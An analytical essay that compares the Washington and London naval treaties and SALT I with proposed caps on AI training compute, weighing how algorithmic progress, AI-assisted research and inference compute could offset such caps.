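After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were planning expensive new battleships. In February 1922 they signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy. The treaty capped each navy's total tonnage of aircraft carriers and of capital ships (battleships and the faster battle cruisers) (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922).

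| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The capital-ship totals are in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.67 : 1.67. The treaty limited each other warship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, so a navy could build as many as it liked.

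The most important of these ships were cruisers, which scouted for the battle fleet, protected merchant ships and hunted the enemy's. Cruisers were as easy to count as battleships, but negotiators could not agree on how many each country needed. According to Hall's *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (1982), the British admiral David Beatty argued that Britain's needs depended on its colonies and trade, regardless of what other navies had. France also refused a limit. Most navies had more small warships than they needed after the war, so leaving them out seemed a small concession for a deal on battleships.

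By 1926 all three leading navies were building cruisers of the maximum size. Hall gives these figures:

| Country | All cruisers, built and building | Their total tonnage | New 10,000-ton cruisers being built | More authorised or projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 63 | 380,670 | 11 | 2 |
| United States | 40 | 334,560 | 2 | 6 |
| Japan | 43 | 289,701 | 6 | 4 |

Most cruisers in service at the end of the war displaced between 3,000 and 5,000 tons, but the treaty's upper limit became the standard size for new ones. In 1925, a newspaper in the New Zealand archive Papers Past was already predicting a new arms race, with cruisers taking the place of battleships.

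### Would navies have built the cruisers anyway?

Navies wanted large cruisers before the treaty. Britain laid down the first of its 9,750-ton Hawkins-class cruisers in 1917. Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, describes a 1920 American plan for ten 10,000-ton cruisers and a Japanese programme of the same year that included twelve cruisers. The United States had commissioned no cruisers between 1908 and 1923, so it was due to replace old ships whatever happened to its battleships.

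The British Admiralty's cruiser requirements are also evidence against the idea that cruisers replaced battleships. In 1927 it wanted five cruisers for every three battleships, which came to 25, plus 45 to guard 80,000 miles of trade routes. It treated the 25 as complements to battleships, so having fewer battleships would reduce the number of cruisers it needed. The other 45 met a separate need that didn't depend on the number of battleships.

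Japan had more reason to treat smaller ships as substitutes for capital ships. Its planners expected to use submarines, night torpedo attacks and carrier aircraft to wear down an American fleet crossing the Pacific before the decisive battle. Pen and Sword's *Warships After London* presents French and Japanese building in the 1920s as compensation for having fewer capital ships. The same cap could therefore divert effort in a navy it left inferior, with little such effect where it left navies equal.

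The treaty's ban on new fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines, may also have strengthened American demand for large cruisers, because a ship with few places to refuel needs a bigger hull. But American officers had wanted such ships before they knew of the ban. The treaty probably did less to create demand for the new cruisers than to fix their size and make them the main measure of who was ahead.

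Even if every new cruiser had been a substitute for capital ships, much of the money saved on capital ships would not have gone into cruisers. The eight capital ships that the Admiralty wanted after the war would have cost £84 million. Britain laid down 13 cruisers of 10,000 tons between 1922 and 1927, at about £3 million each by the 1925 newspaper's estimate, or £39 million in total. The treaty also let Britain build two new battleships. At the cancelled programme's price per ship, these would bring the total to £60 million, still £24 million less than the eight capital ships alone.

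### The attempt to limit cruisers

In 1927 the Americans, British and Japanese met in Geneva to extend the limits to smaller ships. France and Italy declined. The United States proposed that it and Britain each have at most 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers, with every navy free to choose the size of its ships up to the 10,000-ton limit. Britain wanted 70 cruisers and proposed restricting the large ones with 8-inch guns. Under the American cap, 70 cruisers could have averaged at most about 4,300 tons.

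Each side proposed terms that suited the fleet it already wanted. The Americans had few overseas bases and preferred a small number of large, long-range ships, while the British needed many ships and could refuel them around the world. By the end, as the Americans read its offer, Britain was seeking at least 426,000 tons of cruisers. The conference ended without a treaty.

The failure did not lead both countries to build faster. Time reported later that year that Britain would build only one of the three cruisers it had planned for 1928, although President Coolidge was asking for more American ones.

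The three countries reached an agreement in London in 1930, when the Depression had given them all a stronger reason to save money. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, divides cruisers into two classes by gun size and caps the tonnage of both. It also caps destroyers and submarines.

| Limit for the end of 1936 (tons) | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
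|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Other cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

Each country's total for cruisers was lower than its 1926 figure. Britain's came to 339,000 tons, well below what it had sought at Geneva.

Designers then used what the London treaty still allowed. A cruiser with 6-inch guns could still displace 10,000 tons, so the United States built the Brooklyn class, which carried fifteen such guns on a hull as big as a heavy cruiser's. The treaty also exempted warships of 600 tons or less, and Japan put so many weapons on its small torpedo boats that one of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934. The treaty did bring carriers of 10,000 tons or less under the limit. The Washington rules had not counted them, and Japan had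 already started building one.

France and Italy did not accept the new tonnage limits, so the treaty allowed a signatory to exceed its limits if shipbuilding by a country outside them threatened its security. Japan refused to renew the system, which ended in 1936. Hall concludes from its breakdown that limits are vulnerable when they leave out some countries and technologies.

### One missile, several warheads

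In the nuclear case, the treaty did not limit improvements inside the weapons it counted. In May 1972, during the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the United States and the Soviet Union signed an Interim Agreement that froze the number of launchers, meaning the silos and submarine tubes that hold long-range missiles. Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the limits as 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet silos. The Americans could go from 656 submarine tubes to 710 and the Soviets from 740 to 950, but only by dismantling an older launcher for each tube they added.

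The agreement set no limit on warheads. Early missiles each carried one warhead, or a cluster aimed at a single target. A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads on a small manoeuvring stage, often called a bus. After the main engines burn out, the bus adjusts its speed and direction before releasing each warhead. The warheads follow different paths, so one missile can hit several targets far apart.

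The United States gave 550 of its land-based missiles three warheads each and left the other 504 with one. It also put missiles with about ten warheads each into 496 of its submarine tubes, while the other 160 held older missiles that could each attack one target. By the late 1970s, the same 1,710 launchers could attack about 7,300 targets, up from 1,710 a decade earlier.

The table combines the launcher limits, figures from the two governments' 1979 data exchange, and the Pentagon's warhead estimates, which include bombs and missiles on aircraft.

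| | United States, 1972 | United States, 1979 | Soviet Union, 1972 | Soviet Union, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers (Soviet 1972 figure includes some under construction) | 1,710 | 1,710 | 2,358 | 2,348 |
| Strategic warheads | about 5,700 | about 9,200 | about 2,500 | about 5,000 |

### Warheads planned before the freeze

The American programme began before the freeze, so the freeze cannot have caused it. The United States first tested these missiles in flight in 1968 and deployed them from 1970. It had stopped adding launchers in 1967, so the 1972 limit did not stop it from building anything it had planned. According to *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, its only active programme for submarine missiles when the talks began was multiple warheads for the new Poseidon missile. The Pentagon put the American total at about 4,000 warheads in 1970,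 so the total grew by about 850 a year before the agreement and 500 a year over the seven years after it.

In the 1970s, the political scientist Ted Greenwood studied the American decision to put multiple warheads on missiles and found that many parts of the government had wanted them for different reasons. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara saw them as a way to cover more targets without buying more missiles. Warheads did replace launchers in that case, but the United States had set the launcher limit for itself in the 1960s to control costs.

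The Americans had also wanted extra warheads to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. According to the reference entry *SALT Treaties*, a second treaty signed in May 1972 limited each country to two defensive sites with 100 launchers each. This removed much of the original reason for multiple warheads, but the United States kept deploying them. By then the military had other uses for them, and the programmes were well under way.

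The Soviet government approved its designs for such missiles in 1969 and 1970, before the freeze, so the freeze probably did not prompt them, even though the first tests came in 1973. The freeze may still have affected how many the Soviet Union deployed, because each new missile had to go into a launcher that the agreement allowed. Some of the new missiles could lift several times as much as the ones they replaced. The agreement barred converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but the two sides did not agree on a definition of a heavy missile until a treaty signed in 1979.

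The historian John Maurer makes the best case that the treaty redirected competition. He argues that some American officials wanted to limit the number of missiles, where the Soviets were gaining, so that competition would shift to technology, where the United States led. Soon after the signing, Defence Secretary Melvin Laird asked Congress for money to start developing a long-range cruise missile for submarines, which the agreement did not cover. That request is better evidence of diversion than the multiple warheads, because it came after the limit.

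### Changing what the treaty counts

Satellites could photograph silos and submarines but could not show how many warheads a missile carried. Negotiators therefore limited silos and submarines, and engineers improved the warheads inside the missiles. The treaties did not limit accuracy either. Against a hardened silo, halving a warhead's typical miss distance does as much as making its explosion eight times more powerful.

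Later agreements brought the number of warheads under control in stages. *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1975) has a separate article to limit MIRVs and a protocol on how to verify that limit. SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed each side 1,200 launchers for ballistic missiles with multiple warheads, within a larger limit on all launchers and bombers. If a side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. The treaty also limited the number of warheads on each type. The US Senate never ratified it, but both sides broadly kept to its limits for several years.

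START I, signed in 1991, directly limited each side to 6,000 warheads. Negotiators assigned each type of missile a number of warheads and multiplied it by the number of missiles deployed. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry, so this limit also left some weapons uncounted. New START, signed in 2010, instead counted the actual number of warheads on each deployed missile, which inspectors could check.

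### Did military spending still fall?

Much of the postwar fall in British naval spending came before the Washington treaty. Hall reports that spending fell from £334 million in 1918–19 to £84 million by 1920–21, as the country recovered from the war. It stayed there the following year and dropped to about £58 million by 1923–24. The treaty can explain at most that last drop, and the Treasury was demanding cuts anyway.

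Japan's spending is more informative because most of its rise, from $85 million in 1917 to $245 million in 1921, came as the war was ending or afterwards. It then fell by about half by the middle of the decade. A weak economy and rebuilding after the 1923 earthquake contributed, but Japan could not have cut so much while completing its battleship programme. Fanning notes that the government spared cruisers from the cuts. Total spending fell while the share going to ships the treaty did not limit rose.

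Savings are harder to find after SALT I. American military spending, adjusted for inflation, fell until the mid-1970s, largely because of the withdrawal from Vietnam. The limits on missile defence probably saved the United States more than the freeze on launchers, since it had no plans to build more launchers. The Soviet Union was producing eight or nine missile submarines a year and, according to American briefing notes, could have had 80 to 85 modern ones within five years. The agreement limited it to 62. If Moscow had intended to continue at that rate, the freeze saved it the cost of about 20 submarines, but American intelligence estimated that total Soviet military spending kept growing throughout the decade.

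## Can better algorithms replace capped training compute?

When SALT I froze the number of missile launchers, both sides kept putting more warheads on each missile. A training-compute cap leaves AI labs a similar option, because it limits how many operations they may use but not how efficiently they use them.

To a first approximation, a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given capability, efficiency doubles, and a lab using 10^26 operations gets a model that would previously have taken 2 × 10^26. Inputs that multiply have an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, so in this simple model a cap on compute puts no ceiling on capability. A lab held to a tenth of the compute it wanted can compensate with a tenfold gain in efficiency.

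Moving the chips meant for larger training runs to experiments would help a lab find better methods, but only modestly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Experiments took the other 90 percent, so moving all of the training compute to experiments would increase the compute for experiments by 11 percent. More importantly, the estimate implies that a cap on training runs would leave most of a lab's research compute unrestricted, except for any experiments large enough to exceed the cap.

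### How long would a cap hold?

Most recent estimates of algorithmic progress lie between twofold and tenfold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that pretraining efficiency rose 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. Cunningham and colleagues list an older estimate of threefold a year for pretraining, and two estimates for the whole training process, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about sixfold a year, but its data are consistent with anything from no progress to 50-fold a year.

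Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^27 operations to train with today's methods, so a regulator caps training runs at 10^26. The cap keeps that capability out of reach until efficiency has risen tenfold. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, that takes ln 10/ln g years. The table also shows a stricter cap, set at a hundredth of the compute the capability takes today.

| Efficiency gain per year | Cap at a tenth of the compute needed today | Cap at a hundredth |
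|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 3.1 years | 6.2 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |

To keep the same margin, the regulator would have to divide the cap by g every year. If progress is threefold each year (g = 3), a cap of 10^26 would have to fall to about 10^25 within two years.

A fixed cap would still slow progress. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year while efficiency has tripled, so their product has grown about 13-fold a year. Under a binding cap, it would only triple each year. Ho and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from test results. On their scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimate that with training compute held fixed, better algorithms would add about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. At the central estimate,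 freezing training compute would cut the pace of improvement by a little under half, if algorithmic research continued as before.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Nobody can observe efficiency directly, so researchers infer it from the improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. Ho and colleagues first combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C. They then assumed that

C = k · ln F + b,

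where F is the number of training operations, k is how much a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms. To find k, they needed models of different sizes trained in the same way, and they had three such families, all from Meta's Llama series. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute behind a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

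A small error in k changes the answer a lot, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The same method gives fourfold progress a year using only Llama 2 and 20-fold using only Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to leave it out.

The estimates also differ in scope. Some cover only pretraining, while the higher ones tend to include reinforcement learning and other later stages. Some of the progress they all attribute to algorithms may come from better training data. Outsiders have also had to guess the training compute of most leading models since 2024. Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 operations, which is consistent with rapid algorithmic progress but isn't enough to calculate its rate.

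### Does algorithmic research itself need compute?

The table assumes that labs under a cap would keep finding better methods at the same pace. Whether they could do so depends partly on how well researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ between research compute and research staff. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated the lab's headcount, average pay, research compute and the price of renting its chips.

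In their model, a lab's algorithms improve faster when it puts in more research effort, which combines compute and staff according to the constant-elasticity formula used earlier for contests. A lab that wants a given amount of effort at the lowest cost chooses its compute K and staff H so that

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + a constant,

where w is average pay and r is the price of compute. Over the decade, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers, and the labs bought far more of it per person. Whitfill and Wu get a σ of 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

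However, researchers may need to test a method on a model close to the size of the largest ones before they can trust it. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured research compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, dividing it by the compute the lab spent on training. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would make experiments and researchers perfect complements, like a bicycle's frame and wheels.

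The difference comes from price trends. Compute took a growing share of research spending relative to pay. Each operation was getting cheaper relative to a researcher's time, so the growing share means that buyers were substituting towards compute. But near-frontier experiments were getting more expensive, because the largest models grew faster than the price of compute fell. If buyers spent a larger share on these experiments even as they got more expensive, they probably couldn't do without them.

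Neither estimate is solid. The 2.58 estimate falls to 1.49 when only data since 2020 are used, and to 0.89, which is below 1, when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu also point out that if raw compute were the right measure, controlling for training compute shouldn't have changed the result.

A more basic problem with the estimate near zero is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although that number is one of the two inputs whose substitution they want to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure for the same company and year in which experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the Cunningham paper,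 which calls the earlier findings inconclusive.

A cap on training compute would not be effective against algorithmic progress even if σ were near zero. If researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest model, then as chips improve, freezing that size lets them run more experiments for the same money. A lab whose research compute tripled every year while its largest training run stayed the same size could do nine times as many full-scale experiments after two years. Without the cap, growth in the largest models would have used up most of that increase. A low σ would matter much more if all research compute were limited.

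### What past innovations took to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses a more direct method. It lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates from the original papers how much computing power each took to develop.

Many of the 36 innovations took very little compute to develop. Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017. Their published experiments took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. A single training run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations would use as much compute as about 2.5 million such projects. Nine of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, typically because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers didn't need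 to train whole models to check them. Some of these nine still needed many chips at once to test.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under limits much stricter than any training threshold now in law. One limit was the number of operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. The other was hardware no more powerful than eight Nvidia H100 chips. About half of the innovations would have been possible under either limit. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

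The catalogue probably understates how much compute the research used. Papers leave out most failed experiments. They also tend to report a method's first tests, but confirming that the method works in a large model can take far more compute. Barnett could not include the unpublished methods of closed labs and left out reinforcement learning and other later stages of training. The count also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer.

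Barnett expects one bias in the other direction, because researchers with little compute would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. Some innovations that used more compute than a limit would allow might therefore have been possible within it. Formula One teams made similar savings when the sport rationed their simulations.

The compute used to develop new methods is also rising. It grew about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that took more than a negligible amount. If that continues, the typical one will take around 10^24 operations by 2028. A training cap of 10^26 operations would still allow such work, but a cap of 10^24 might not.

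### Methods that work best at large scale

A lab can discover a method with little compute and still need a great deal of compute to benefit from it. Gundlach and colleagues tested for this by training small language models with and without particular innovations and comparing how much compute each model needed to predict text equally well. Most of the innovations improved efficiency less than twofold.

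The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the design it replaced, grew with scale. The LSTM took about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the amount of training compute used in 2023, about 10^22 operations, and estimate that even an early form of the Transformer was 352 times as efficient as an LSTM at that scale.

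Labs made another change of this kind in 2022, when researchers found a better way to divide a compute budget between model size and the amount of training text. At 2023 budgets, this multiplied the gain by a further 3.7, while all the other innovations in the calculation together multiplied it by only about 2.6. The total gain is 3,360-fold, and the two changes whose benefits depend on scale account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

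This result casts doubt on the durations in the earlier table. The Transformer arrived in 2017, but its measured advantage kept growing because labs kept training larger models. Under a cap, that growth would stop. A 2.6-fold gain over 11 years is only about 9 percent a year, and at that rate a lab would need 26 years to raise its efficiency tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect limits on compute, including regulatory ones, to slow algorithmic progress, possibly by a lot. Such limits could also make the best methods harder to recognise, because an innovation that matters at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test.

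Nine percent a year is too low for a forecast, though, because it leaves out the next invention comparable to the Transformer. A capped lab that made such an invention would immediately get its full benefit at the capped scale. Progress might then come in occasional large jumps, which would be harder for a regulator to plan for than a steady rate. A cap of 10^26 would also let researchers test methods at scales far above those in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

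Those experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the 2023 figures are extrapolated over several orders of magnitude. Better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The study also stops in 2023, before labs began using reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what the finding could mean for a cap. Let A be the quality of the available algorithms and T the training compute. In the usual model, capability is A × T. Suppose instead that it is

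C = min(A, T) × T,

so that better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. If a cap holds T at 10, capability rises with A until A also reaches 10 and then stays at 100, however good the algorithms become. In this case a cap does impose a ceiling, as it does in a contest when σ is below 1.

But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that labs may have developed methods suited to large scale because they expected to keep scaling up. A lab facing a permanent cap would have more reason to look for methods that get the most out of small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. Data from years of rapid growth in compute can't show how successful that search would be.

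### When AI does the research

The evidence so far comes almost entirely from research done by people, but a lab under a training cap could use its remaining chips to run more AI systems that do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

Economists have begun to model a feedback loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI models, which speed up the search for better algorithms. They ask whether progress could keep accelerating if training compute and the number of human researchers stopped growing. These conditions are stricter than a cap, which would freeze only training compute, so progress that accelerated under them should also accelerate under a cap.

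Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of the links in this loop, and progress accelerates on its own if the product is above 1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives the first link a strength of 1. Each 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more point on the index makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

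Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual return has been about 9 percent per point on the index since early 2025. They base this on Anthropic engineers' reports that AI made them four times as productive, and on the 16 points the company's models had gained. They think the engineers' estimate is too high, but also that the return is rising. If the return stays below 15 percent, algorithms would keep improving under a cap, but more and more slowly unless the lab added researchers or experiments.

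In an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. AI labour may therefore be a good substitute for human researchers on the easy improvements but a poor one on the rest.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research has two requirements. AI must take over a growing share of research tasks, and it must use less compute on the tasks it already does. For progress to accelerate, each doubling of total research effort must at least double the amount of AI labour that a given stock of chips supplies. The central estimate is 1.07 doublings, barely above that threshold, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. The share of tasks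 that AI can do is growing more than fast enough.

Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability because the inputs are so uncertain. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty. One of the four estimates behind that rate is the part of Gundlach and colleagues' gains that doesn't depend on scale. Using that estimate alone would lower the central figure from 1.07 to about 0.1, and the acceleration would disappear. Tadepalli's model also leaves out experiment compute and training compute, so it can't show whether a shortage of either would stop the loop.

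### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei had called for a slowdown in AI development in a September essay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

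In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Lifland notes that Anthropic continued its research and development during the delay.

In a rough calculation separate from the project's model, postponing a training run by six weeks can set progress back by only a few days. The postponed run will start with better methods. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, six weeks of progress is equivalent to about 14 percent more training compute, and if it grows sixfold, about 23 percent. Researchers can use the waiting chips for experiments. The main loss is that they get the new AI model's help six weeks late. If that model would make their work 10 percent faster,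 they lose about four days of progress, and the extra experiments may recover part of that. If it would make their work 50 percent faster, they lose two weeks.

This reasoning applies to dangers that appear a few model generations from now. If the postponed model were the first dangerous one, the delay would be much closer to six weeks.

Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Gundlach and colleagues' findings suggest one possible reason. If researchers can recognise some improvements only in a very large run, postponing the run also delays part of the research. Even so, Lifland expects more from a rule that would make Anthropic wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research, because the wait would recur with every model.

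Amodei instead judges the delay against the gaps between competitors. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic wanted time to protect the next model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident prompted the decision. Six weeks of security and alignment work could be worth having even if the pause delays dangerous capabilities by only three days.

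A reply to StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' capabilities to safety work. That would leave less research effort to make up for the delay.

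## Can computing at run time replace training compute?

A lab under a training cap can also use more computing to run its existing model on each task. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes about two operations per parameter in use, so longer answers and repeated attempts use more inference compute.

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, distinguish two ways to spend it. In sequential scaling, the model reasons at length before it answers, which lets it take a problem in steps and correct mistakes. In parallel scaling, it makes many separate attempts, and a vote or a test picks one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

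1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts, but the right answer still has to be recognised. Software can test a program or check a formal proof with little computing, whereas a vote among 50 answers may well pick a wrong one.

Teams of AI agents combine the two methods. One model plans the work, and others do parts of it at the same time. A team can also save money. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, Claude Fable 5 reached 96 percent of its solo performance on a web-research test at 46 percent of the cost when it planned the work and delegated to a cheaper model.

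### The exchange rate

The research group Epoch AI published the first broad estimates in July 2023, before labs had released reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* drew on experiments with board games, image recognition, language and code.

| Kind of task | Reduction in training compute | Increase in inference compute per task |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts | about 10-fold | 10- to 100-fold |
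| Tasks that break down into steps | about 100-fold | 100- to 1,000-fold |
| Coding problems and formal proofs with cheap checks | 1,000- to 10,000-fold | 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold |

Newer data roughly agree with the first row. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared models on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. To score 70 percent, the best models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. The paper reports this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the token counts imply only 14-fold. The increase in run-time operations was probably even smaller, because models with less training tend to be smaller and use fewer operations per token. The training compute of most closed models is again an outside estimate.

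If making up for a tenfold cut in training always takes the same multiple of inference, the two inputs combine as in the multiplied formula, and σ is 1. But this trade-off holds only over a limited range. Ruiloba Portilla's lines of equal performance are roughly L-shaped, so beyond a certain point more inference no longer makes up for less training, and σ falls towards zero. An early Epoch AI study concluded that the constant-elasticity formula, which keeps σ the same everywhere, might not describe the trade-off well enough.

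### Where extra inference helps

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They allowed 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens and let the models submit answers repeatedly. Scores on advanced mathematics, expert questions and computer tasks kept rising well past the usual token limits. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, every model's score levelled off within the usual limit, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. AISI suggests that more compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

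Some of these gains depended on feedback that real users can't always give. In half of the main runs and all of the cybersecurity runs, the software showed the model whether it had succeeded. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a theoretical paper, similarly concludes that extra inference beats extra training when the task is easy enough and the method for choosing an answer is good, and that this advantage shrinks as tasks get harder.

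Even where more inference keeps helping, each further improvement takes more computing than the last. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Better models have improved results more. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent. At 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That increase reflects better methods as well as more training compute, but a tenfold increase in tokens would not have brought GPT-4o close to Opus 4.6.

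### Training once, paying on every use

A lab pays for training once and for inference every time somebody uses the model. Amer, Dialameh and colleagues (2026), in *FLOP-Efficient Training*, calculate how much use it takes for extra inference to cancel out a saving in training. Suppose a lab would normally train a model on D tokens but stops after a share r of them, and then needs λ times as much inference to get equally good answers. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and inference takes two. The saving in training therefore covers

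3(1 − r)D/(λ − 1)

tokens of ordinary use. Amer and colleagues have a 6 where this formula has a 3, because they assume that a training token costs six times as much as an inference token. At the usual rates it costs three times as much, so their break-even figures should be halved.

In experiments, a partly trained version of TinyLlama, a small model, matched the fully trained version on a coding test when it had eight attempts at each problem and the fully trained version had one. The partly trained version had used 92 percent less training compute. When both had eight attempts, the fully trained version did better. Rivals in a contest can all buy more attempts, so the second comparison is often the relevant one.

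The same reasoning applies to a cap. Suppose a lab wants to train with 10^27 operations but a cap limits it to 10^26, which saves 9 × 10^26. Suppose also that the model uses 200 billion parameters for each token with or without the cap, so a token takes 4 × 10^11 operations. The table shows how many tasks the lab could run before the extra inference used up the saving.

| Extra inference needed to match the larger training run | Short tasks (normally 25,000 tokens) | Long agent tasks (normally 10 million tokens) |
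|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 10 billion | 25 million |
| 30-fold | 3.1 billion | 7.8 million |
| 100-fold | 0.9 billion | 2.3 million |

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues estimate that language models receive billions of queries a day, so a popular service could pass these limits within days. A lab that wanted only a million short answers, perhaps for its own research, would use only 0.03 percent of the saving at the 30-fold rate. The cap would greatly increase the compute needed for mass use of that capability but would barely affect a few valuable uses.

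The extra cost may not last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a task that cost 30 times too much would become affordable in about one and a half to two years. But part of this decline comes from training small models on the answers of larger ones, so a cap on large models could slow it.

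Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, find that a lab expecting to make many attempts at run time does best to train a much smaller model on much more text than it otherwise would, because each attempt then takes less compute. A cap on training compute would allow this, since it limits only the product of model size and amount of text. The models they trained all had fewer than 1 billion parameters, and the tasks were simple.

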